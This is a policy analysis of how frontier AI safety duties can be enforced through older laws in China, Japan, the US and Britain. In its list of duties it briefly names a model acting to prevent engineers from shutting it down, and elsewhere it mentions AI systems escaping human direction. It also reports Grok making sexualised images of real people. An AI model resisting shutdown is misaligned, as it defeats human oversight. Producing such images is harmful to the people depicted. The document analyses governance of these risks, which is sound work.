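# Enforcing AI safety duties through older laws: what can be penalised and what cannot

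## What does it mean to enforce an AI safety duty through an older law?

Borrowed enforcement means enforcing an AI rule or guideline with the penalties, regulators and powers of an older law written for another purpose, such as data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection or fighting crime. Many governments depend on it because their AI rules and advice carry few or no penalties of their own. A company that ignores them therefore risks penalties mainly under the older law.

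The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines them more precisely, by computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies are candidates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, covers nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

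### Nine safety duties

A safety duty is something that a government asks or requires a frontier developer to do to prevent serious harm. SB 53 contains several. So does the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow in order to comply with the EU's AI Act; the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of it for the most advanced models. Those two texts, together with the promises developers have made, yield nine duties:

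1. Test for dangerous capabilities: before release, the developer runs a trial to see whether novices get further towards making a pathogen with the model than without it.
2. Publish and follow a safety framework: the developer announces which safeguards it will add at which level of risk, and then adds them.
3. Secure model weights: the developer stops an employee from walking out with the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever holds a copy can run it.
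4. Report serious incidents and near misses: the developer tells the authorities within days that its model played a part in a cyberattack, or nearly did.
5. Admit outside evaluators: the developer lets independent testers examine the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
6. Supervise internal deployment: the developer monitors a model that is already writing code on the company's own servers, months before the public sees it.
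7. Keep the ability to stop or correct a model: engineers can shut down a running model even if it acts to prevent them.
8. Halt when a set risk level is reached: the developer holds back a release because the model has crossed a danger line that the company drew beforehand.
9. Protect staff who raise concerns: the developer does not fire or sue an engineer who takes a safety worry to a regulator.

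Some of these duties are firmer than others. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report critical safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, though the protection it describes is for employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. The duty to halt has rested largely on companies' own promises, which have been weakening. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they neared a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This has led to interest in penalties and in which laws could provide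 them.

### Three arrangements

An AI rule can include a referral clause, which sends breaches to other named laws for punishment, as China has done. The clause tells companies and officials where to find the penalties. How much it adds depends on whether the named law describes the same misconduct.

A legislature can also pass an AI statute without penalties, as Japan did with its AI Promotion Act. Such a statute may set out what companies ought to do and give officials a mandate to look into problems, but a company can be fined only under another law.

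The lightest arrangement is guidance alone, meaning official advice that creates no legal duty. Singapore and Australia rely heavily on it. Guidance can still have some indirect legal effect, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what the guidance recommended. But ignoring it is not an offence, so the regulator has to prove a breach of the older law on that law's own terms.

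### Why governments choose them

Part of the appeal of using an older law is that a privacy authority or consumer agency already has investigators, lawyers and a budget. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that four in five of the bodies they mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Companies have been fighting such agencies in court for years, so both sides know roughly how far a demand for documents can go and how large a fine will survive an appeal. A new AI regulator would have to settle those limits from scratch.

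The other part is legal. Many of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal, whatever tool the offender uses. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, made this argument in September 2026. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes her as writing that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, unvetted or defective products. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, added a political worry in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). AI companies had been asking for immunity from collusion law, a regulator that handles only AI, and a federal override of state laws. Teachout saw all three proposals as ways to separate AI regulation from the law that binds everyone else, and a separate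 regime can turn out weaker than the existing one.

The most striking evidence that older laws can work comes from export controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that late the same day, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). It had used no AI statute and imposed no fine. It's hard to think of an AI-specific law that has worked faster. But the letter restricted who could use the models and did not order Anthropic to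 test anything. It also came from the government of the country where Anthropic is based.

The record is thinner elsewhere. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, judges India's consumer protection act broadly adequate for AI, but only for consumer-facing systems. It finds no AI-related consumer cases in the courts, and suspects that agencies lack the technical skill to bring them and that consumers don't know they can. In Australia, Industry Minister Tim Ayres has presented the lack of a standalone AI act as pragmatic realism, while a commentary from the Lowy Institute calls reliance on legacy law "a structural gamble" because some risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security at once. Khan doesn't think older law is enough either. Three weeks after the September post, she was calling on Congress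 to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

### A five-part test

The claim that a particular older law can enforce a particular AI safety duty is narrow enough to check, unlike the claim that "existing law is enough". Checking it means answering five questions, and if the answer to any of them is clearly no, the law usually cannot enforce the duty.

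Older laws differ in whether they cover AI developers. Data protection law applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including every company with a chatbot. A law on critical infrastructure may apply only to the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals, and not to the developer whose model they use.

A law's trigger is the event that must occur before a duty or penalty applies. It may be the breach itself or only a later harm, and small differences in the trigger matter a great deal. For example, a developer that has signed the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. SB 53 also lists the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copies a model and does nothing with it, the theft therefore triggers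 the European duty but probably not the Californian one. Both of those texts were written with AI in mind. Older statutes, written to deal with hackers or faulty appliances, are likely to fit worse.

A regulator needs evidence to enforce a safety duty, and outsiders mostly can't obtain it. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and four of the nine companies never returned its questionnaire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, in part because no standardised external audits exist. An agency that can compel documents is better placed than a nonprofit relying on a survey, but it needs a reason to open an investigation and must know which documents to request.

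The nine companies in the index are from the United States, China and, in Mistral's case, France, so for a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra, the developer at fault will nearly always be foreign. The older law therefore has to cover companies that serve local users from overseas, and the regulator needs something it can act against, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or the company's access to the local market.

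Enforcement depends on whether the consequence is large enough to matter. A fine that a company earns back in an afternoon is effectively a fee. Losing permission to offer a product can hurt a company even without a fine, as happened to Anthropic during its eighteen days under the export directive.

A duty is practically unenforceable if the law allows no penalty for breaching it, which is the case when it fails on coverage or trigger. The same is true if breaches would hardly ever be discovered or punished, or if offenders would hardly ever feel the penalty. This happens when the duty fails on evidence, reach or consequence, even if the statutes look complete.

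### Two cases

In October 2026 the research outlet Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that offers access to many companies' models, had left a store of files open on the internet. Tech Times reported 17.6 million exposed files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information (*AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026), while Fadilpašić reported over 18 million (*Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, 2026). Nobody confirmed any malicious access. 302.ai is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer could make the same mistake.

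If a developer left users' chats in an open database, data protection law would have a good chance of working, because the case can pass all five parts of the test. The law covers the developer because it handles personal data. The trigger is the poor security or the exposure itself, and under many such laws the regulator can act before anyone misuses the chats. Evidence is unusually easy to get, because anyone who finds an open database can see it from outside. Reach and consequence vary by country, but data protection laws often apply to foreign companies with local users, and some allow large fines.

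Data protection law enforces a duty to keep customers' chats private, which is not one of the nine duties and only partly overlaps with the duty to secure model weights. If the open store had held model weights and no chats, the leak could have been far more dangerous and the data protection case much weaker, because that law covers only information about people.

Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 puts expert-level help of that kind first in its list of catastrophic risks. Suppose also that the country has only older laws and nobody has misused the model so far. Criminal and consumer law apply to companies of every sort, including this developer, but something has to trigger them. Weapons offences generally require someone to make a weapon, or to help knowingly. Product liability generally requires an injured person,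 and data protection law requires personal data. So a prosecutor has nothing to charge when the developer skips the test. If an attack follows, the prosecutor may have a case, but years late, and will have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model.

A developer that had told customers it ran the test would be at greater legal risk, because consumer law can punish a false claim. The offence would be the false claim, not the failure to test. Awkwardly, this makes a company that did no testing and never promised any legally safer than one that promised testing but fell short.

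Weak testing is a real problem. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) got an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. An F does not prove that a company skipped its tests, since the graders saw mainly what companies chose to publish. A regulator would start with much the same information, so the case is also weak on evidence.

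Khan would dispute that older law fails at the trigger, at least in the United States. The September post used the word "unvetted", and Wright describes the legal theory behind it. US law bans "unfair methods of competition". In a 1934 case about a confectioner, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, the Supreme Court held that this covers conduct that forces rivals either to lose business or to adopt a practice they feel morally bound to avoid, even if the practice is not a crime. A developer that saves months by skipping safety tests puts its rivals in that position. On this reading, skipping the tests is itself the breach, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for an attack. The argument is serious, but Wright's article cites no ruling that applies it to an AI developer, and a regulator in Japan, Singapore or Australia would need an equally open-ended clause in its own law.

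## How do China's AI rules borrow their penalties?

China has many rules specifically for AI but no general AI law. Ministries and agencies issued most of the rules, and Chinese law lets those bodies set only small fines. For heavier penalties, the rules refer officials to older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

Officials can use an older statute's penalties when a company breaks an AI rule by doing something that statute already forbids, such as leaking users' chats. If the company breaches only the AI rule, for example by launching a chatbot without the required assessment, officials can warn it or suspend its service under the main rules on generative AI, but they can't fine it.

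### Why ministries can set only small fines

Chinese legal rules have ranks. The National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules. The most important of these agencies for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Notices, guidelines and frameworks rank below all of these.

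The Administrative Penalty Law, translated in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021), ties the severity of a penalty to the rank of the document that creates it:

- A law can create any penalty, including detention.
- An administrative regulation can create any penalty that does not restrict personal freedom.
- A departmental rule can fill in the details of a penalty that a law or regulation already provides, but it can't go beyond the range set there. If no law or regulation covers the matter, the rule can create a warning, public criticism or a limited fine.
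- A lower-ranking national document, such as a guideline, can create no penalty at all.

The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on how to apply the penalty law, caps ministries' fines at 100,000 yuan, about $15,000. A ministry also can't exceed the fine that existing laws impose for similar misconduct. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan if the breach concerns people's lives and health or financial security and has done harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

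So a referral clause is the practical way for the CAC to threaten a company with a fine in the millions. But the low cap is partly a political choice, because the State Council could issue an AI regulation with much larger fines without waiting for the legislature.

### The penalty article of the Interim Measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued China's main rules on chatbots and image generators in July 2023. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers have to use lawfully obtained training data, protect what users type, label generated images and video, and stop illegal content. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details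 of their algorithms with the authorities.

Article 21 contains the referral clause. An official who finds a breach would work through it roughly like this:

1. Look for a penalty in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, or another law or administrative regulation. If one of them punishes the conduct, apply that penalty.
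2. If none does, warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline.
3. If the company refuses, or the circumstances are serious, order it to suspend the service.

Police penalties and criminal charges remain possible throughout, and Chinese prosecutors have already pursued the developers of a chatbot.

The second and third steps include no fine, not even the 100,000 yuan that a ministry can sometimes set for itself, so any fine must come from the first step. If a provider illegally gives users' chats to another company, the official can use the fines in the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers that directly. If a provider fails to stop banned content, the most likely match is the Cybersecurity Law, which punishes network operators that don't stop the transmission of prohibited information. That law fits less closely, because the duty concerns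 what users publish and a chatbot writes its own output.

If a provider skips the security assessment, the official is unlikely to find a penalty for it in the older laws. The penalty chapters of the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws don't mention this assessment. They cover other violations, such as selling key network equipment without certification. The official therefore moves to the second step and issues a warning.

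The suspension power is also legally uncertain. Under the penalty law, an order to suspend business is a penalty, but not one of the few that ministries may create themselves. The agencies presumably see suspending a single service as a corrective measure. But the State Council has told ministries in its notice not to pass off penalties as other measures, and companies have the right to challenge penalties in court. Few Chinese AI companies would want to sue the CAC, so the courts may never settle the question.

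### How large the borrowed fines can be

The table gives the highest fines in the three main statutes. The figures come from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and from the National People's Congress' official translations, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) and *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

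| Law | Breaches that carry the highest fine | Maximum for the company | Maximum for a responsible individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Law | Security failures, or failures to stop banned content, with exceptionally severe consequences | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) | 1 million yuan |
| Data Security Law | Endangering national interests by breaking the rules on "core data"; serious cases of sending "important data" abroad | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan, for sending data abroad |
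| Personal Information Protection Law | Serious mishandling of personal information | 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan, and a possible ban from senior posts |

Most breaches carry penalties well below these maximums. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that neglects its basic security duties can be fined at most 50,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to fix the problem or the failure does damage, and to 2 million yuan after an incident such as a large-scale data leak. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for ordinary operators from 100,000 yuan to 2 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

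It is less clear who can face the 10-million-yuan fine for a security failure. The Library of Congress reads it as applying only to operators of critical infrastructure. In CSET's translation, the clause also refers back to ordinary network operators, although the only example it gives is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. An AI developer would argue for the narrower reading.

Officials can't add together fines under the three laws either. If one act breaks several provisions, the Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine, under the provision that sets the highest amount.

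The largest fines are for breaches of personal information rules, which matter least to frontier safety. These fines can reach 5% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, that is 500 million yuan, fifty times the maximum under either of the other two laws. Only those two laws are relevant to a developer that loses its model weights, so it would be fined at most 10 million yuan and probably far less.

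### The new AI article has no penalty

The same amendments added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision. It imposes no duty on companies, so it gives the CAC no new grounds to penalise a developer for unsafe AI.

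The penalty chapter confirms this. Most of Articles 61 to 75 list the earlier articles whose breach they punish, and none of them lists Article 20. A few general clauses, including one that puts offenders on a public credit record, apply to any violation of the law, but they too require a violation.

Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) describes adding AI provisions to existing laws as a flexible substitute for a national AI law. It reports that Zhang Yanlai, who directs the Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, sees Article 20 as a legal foundation for future AI safety regulations. The Administrative Penalty Law gives this view some support, because when a law sets no penalty for a violation, the State Council can add one through a regulation that implements the law. An AI safety regulation under Article 20 could therefore create both the missing duties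 and fines for breaking them.

The amendments also extended the law from foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure to any overseas activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are grave, the authorities can freeze the offender's assets. This might apply to a foreign developer whose model had broken into Chinese networks, but it wouldn't apply to one that had only skipped its tests.

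### Rules for AI companions

China's rules on human-like AI services show how little has changed since 2023. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Providers must carry out safety assessments, guard against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly users. These duties resemble product safety rules more than most Chinese AI rules do.

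Five agencies jointly issued the rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to the translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), published by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, the rules are based on the same three statutes as before and a regulation on protecting minors online.

A departmental rule does not gain rank when more agencies sign it, so large fines for AI companions have to come from a higher-ranking text. The regulation on minors ranks high enough to carry fines, so children may be better protected than adults. For a breach that no law or regulation covers, the agencies could at most provide for warnings, public criticism and a capped fine. If a chatbot damaged a user's health, the 200,000-yuan cap might apply, but that is only about $29,000.

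### What the CAC punished in September 2026

On September 15, 2026, the CAC published ten recent cases from around the country. The notice, which appears in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), lists which laws each company broke and what happened to it, but omits company names and amounts.

Four cases involved poor network or data security, and all ended in fines. A Shanghai electronics company had left a weak administrator password on its website since 2020, and attackers planted malicious code there in April 2026. In Beijing, an employee angry about a contract renewal put a malicious program into an app with about 350,000 users before leaving. Officials fined the employer for failing to supervise its staff and software, and passed the employee's case to the police.

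A hospital in Henan was fined for poor security, although the notice reports no data theft. Inspectors had found a weak password that exposed patient records and told the hospital to fix its systems. When they checked again, the licences for its firewall and other security tools had expired, and 700 vulnerabilities remained, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. A preventive safety duty ought to work this way, by allowing penalties before any data is stolen.

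The case closest to a frontier developer's problems comes from Anhui. A data company built a digital archive with a version of an open-source tool that allowed unauthorised access, and forgot to delete its test data. Someone stole more than 2,400 audit reports, contracts and other internal files. Officials fined the company and the manager responsible under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. They didn't need the Personal Information Protection Law, because the case was about internal company documents. A Chinese developer that left its model weights equally exposed could probably expect similar treatment. The case is a success for borrowed enforcement, although a fine for exposing model weights would be small compared with their value.

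Penalties were more mixed in cases about personal information. A Chongqing property company paid a fine for collecting more than 5,000 customers' facial images for marketing without their separate consent, and a Shanghai technology company paid one for sending users' details to data centres abroad without the required assessment. A Guangdong company whose device exposed information about users' vehicles got only a warning, as did the operator of a Zhejiang running app that would not work without access to users' phones and storage.

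Neither of the two AI cases led to a fine. A Sichuan company ran a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat, that generated text and images. The company hadn't added the visible labels or hidden file markers that China requires on AI content, and it hadn't done its security assessment properly. Officials ordered the mini-program offline. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that resold access to several large models, and it had done no security assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the violation and deal strictly with the people responsible.

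The difference is that the notice cites only departmental rules, including the Interim Measures, in the two AI cases, while in each of the other eight it cites at least one statute that carries fines. The Jiangsu outcome, a warning and an order to put things right, is what Article 21 provides when no older law applies.

The Jiangsu company may instead have benefited from leniency, because Chinese law allows officials to waive the penalty for a first offence that does little harm and is quickly corrected. Ten cases that the regulator picked for publicity can't show which explanation is right, but earlier AI cases look similar. In April 2026, officials punished three online platforms for labelling failures with measures that included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). *China's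 CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps, among those that the CAC sanctioned over labels that year.

The Jiangsu case at least makes clear who has to comply. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, a commentary on the notice, warns resellers not to assume that the duties rest only with the company that trained the model. It adds that not every product that calls a large model will need an assessment. The regulator can therefore act against the many businesses between a frontier developer and the public, but the company it punishes may have no control over how the model behaves.

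### Control without fines

Fines may be a poor measure of enforcement. The CAC's largest AI effort of 2026 was a national campaign against misuse, and the totals in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) include no fines. By early September, officials had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The providers of the Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output. The app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had toughened their checks on developers and started to recheck apps already listed.

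Defenders of the Chinese approach have a strong argument that companies needing a security assessment and filing before launch have good reason to satisfy the regulator, because a blocked launch costs more than most of the fines in the table. The check also comes before any harm, while many older laws apply only afterward.

The Interim Measures also help regulators gather evidence, because providers must explain their training data, models and algorithms to inspectors on request. Chinese rules can also apply to a developer whose technology is used in another company's product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that the rules on synthetic media require filings both from services that could sway public opinion and from the companies that supply their technology.

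Each of the three main statutes also gives officials softer powers. When they find a significant risk, they can summon a company's managers and demand that the company deal with it, without having to show that anyone has suffered harm. Because developers in China depend on the goodwill of the authorities, an interview may be enough to make them comply.

This argument is convincing for companies that sell to the Chinese public. The American export directive against Anthropic worked in a similar way, by threatening the company's access to users rather than its money. But control over a company improves safety only if officials ask for the right things, and so far they have mostly asked about content. The security assessment applies to services that might influence public opinion. In both September AI cases, the notice identified the danger as one to "content security". The 2026 campaign targeted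 false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

The Interim Measures have the same emphasis. They require providers to respect "Core Socialist Values", avoid discrimination and protect intellectual property. They don't require anyone to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, or to ensure that engineers can shut it down. The CAC could probably change this easily by adding dangerous-capability tests to the assessment. Chinese developers would have to take the tests seriously, even without a fine, because the means of enforcing such a duty already exist.

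The check before launch is also easier to evade than it sounds. The Jiangsu company ran two websites without an assessment, and when officials caught it, its formal penalty was a warning. A large developer with a famous chatbot couldn't skip the assessment unnoticed, but smaller services that resell the same models evidently can, at least for a while.

### Models the public never sees

The bigger gap is before a model is released to the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies and research bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures would not apply to a developer that used a highly capable model internally for a year, or to a service sold only abroad.

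The Measures are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service. A company that turns a downloaded model into a public chatbot clearly fits this definition, but the developer that posted the weights may not, even though it made the model and nobody can recall the copies.

Older statutes partly fill this gap. The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who builds or runs a network in China, whether or not the public can use it, so a developer must protect the servers that hold an unreleased model. But the law is about protecting the network from intruders and doesn't require a company to watch what its own model does there, even though much of the danger of internal deployment comes from what the model itself might do.

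China does have official advice on that danger. Version 3.0 of the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, covers loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Mills reports that it also covers open-source models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The article overstates the framework's legal force by describing it as mandating controls. The framework is guidance, so it can't create penalties, and the State Council's notice would void any it contained. Developers may follow it anyway, since the CAC also oversees their filings.

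Export controls might reach models that the Interim Measures leave out. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, which in practice means controlling where their weights go. The draft would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

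The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and a licence requirement applies even if no one has been harmed. The controls would cover a company that knowingly sends a model abroad, but they wouldn't require it to test the model first, and they would do little about theft. The exemptions also favour open release, which spreads model weights more widely than any export contract could.

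Lawsuits are another possibility, and the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI liability in September 2026. Under Chinese law, a company whose handling of personal information harms people must compensate them unless it proves it was not at fault. But a claim for compensation needs an injured claimant, so it can't enforce a duty to test.

The remaining option is new legislation, and Chinese scholars have written at least two complete drafts of an AI law. The Model AI Law, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require permits for the riskiest kinds of AI, set out in a "negative list". A 2024 draft by another group of legal scholars would place special duties on developers of "critical AI". Neither has official standing. If the legislature adopted either one, it would have the rank of a law, which can impose duties on developers before they release anything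 and set a fine of any size for breaking them. The Jiangsu company's missing assessment would then be an offence in itself, and officials would no longer have to look for a penalty in the cybersecurity and data laws, which have none for it.

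## What can Japan do when an AI developer ignores official guidance?

Japanese officials can question an AI developer, advise it to change its conduct and probably name it publicly. The country's AI law doesn't let them fine the developer or suspend its service, so to penalise it they would need to find that it had broken an older law. Defenders of this arrangement usually say that companies in Japan follow official advice anyway. In January 2026 the government tried advising X, the social network whose built-in chatbot, Grok, was altering photographs to make people appear undressed, and a week later X had not replied.

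### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to speed up the development and use of AI. A one-page government summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, gives two reasons for the law: Japan is lagging behind in AI, and many citizens are worried about it. Most of the 28 articles deal with matters such as research, computing facilities, education and a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), four articles matter for enforcement:

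- Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI. These businesses "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The headquarters adopted a set in December 2025.
- Article 16 has the government study AI trends and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. It can then give guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures".
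- Article 25 lets the headquarters ask private companies for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary".

No article sets a fine. Nor does any article let officials demand documents, inspect a company's offices or stop a product.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* treats businesses' duty to cooperate as a non-binding "reasonable efforts" obligation, which is common in Japanese legislation. The Act's wording leaves room for a stricter reading, because businesses must cooperate, while Article 6 asks research institutes only to "endeavor to cooperate". But the stricter reading would change little, because the Act attaches no consequence to refusing and it is hard to say what cooperating with a piece of advice involves.

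Lawyers expect the sanction to be publicity. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, the government may issue guidance and publicly disclose relevant information. The Future of Privacy Forum, relying on Japanese news reports, thinks officials could name companies in serious cases, and that the damage to a company's brand might be a powerful deterrent in Japan. The Act doesn't mention naming, so officials would have to rely on its general wording about information and other measures. They would also have to be careful, because Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with official guidance voluntary and forbids officials to treat a company worse for not following it.

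Japan's Act has no referral clause like China's. The Japanese version of the government's summary describes the new law as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, lists competition, intellectual property and product safety law as binding backstops, along with the personal information law, which Japan has been reforming. Japanese prosecutors have also used criminal law against people who misused AI.

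### What Japan asked of X

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. The nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the week starting on Christmas Day. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

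xAI, which develops Grok, is one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the case shows how a company close to the frontier responds to official requests. The harm differs from the catastrophic risks behind most of the nine safety duties, but the remedy was similar because it also required putting safeguards on a model.

On January 9, 2026, the Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. The questions concerned X's measures against deepfakes and other images that violate privacy or intellectual property, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. X had not answered by January 16, when Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security and AI strategy, made the request public. Reuters' *Japan probing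 Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) quotes Onoda as promising to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve.

The January request had a thin legal basis. Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), which carries a Kyodo report, says the government also wanted to know how X planned to deal with the problem, and might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement. The request was therefore milder than formal guidance. It could have rested on Article 16 or Article 25, but officials probably didn't need statutory authority to ask X a question. It is unclear whether the Cabinet Office later issued the guidance.

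X and xAI did change Grok, but Japan can't take much credit for it. On January 9, X limited the Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to all X users. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain had opened a formal investigation and California's attorney general had announced another. On January 16, California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) demanded an immediate halt, citing existing criminal and civil law.

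SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that X's January changes also restricted image generation in places where such images are illegal. National Technology News' *Japan ‘launches government probe’ into Grok* adds that the company did not specify the places. This is awkward for a country that relies on guidance, because a government has to ban the images, not just advise against them, for a rule like that to cover its country.

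Japan has a binding platform law, in force since April 2025, that requires the largest social networks to handle takedown requests promptly. It can help someone get a fake picture removed, but it deals with posts and doesn't require anyone to change the AI model that produced the picture.

### What regulators with binding powers achieved

Britain's Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its changes, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued its investigation. Companies must by law answer Ofcom's questions accurately, completely and on time, and can expect fines if they don't. This power to compel answers is Ofcom's clearest advantage over Japan, whose written questions X could ignore.

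Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases a court can order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

The case has been slow. Ofcom planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use their own accounts to examine X and Grok. It found that people who had not verified their age could sometimes still see pornography on X, and the company fixed this after Ofcom raised it. But that problem was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. On October 14, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. It had not yet reached even a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters,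 reported that in tests Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom's powers also did not extend to the developer. On February 3, the regulator decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, leaving only X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children. Ofcom could penalise X for what appeared on its site, but it could not require xAI to retrain its model. Britain's data protection authority opened investigations into both companies the same day, so the older data protection law covered a developer that the newer platform law did not.

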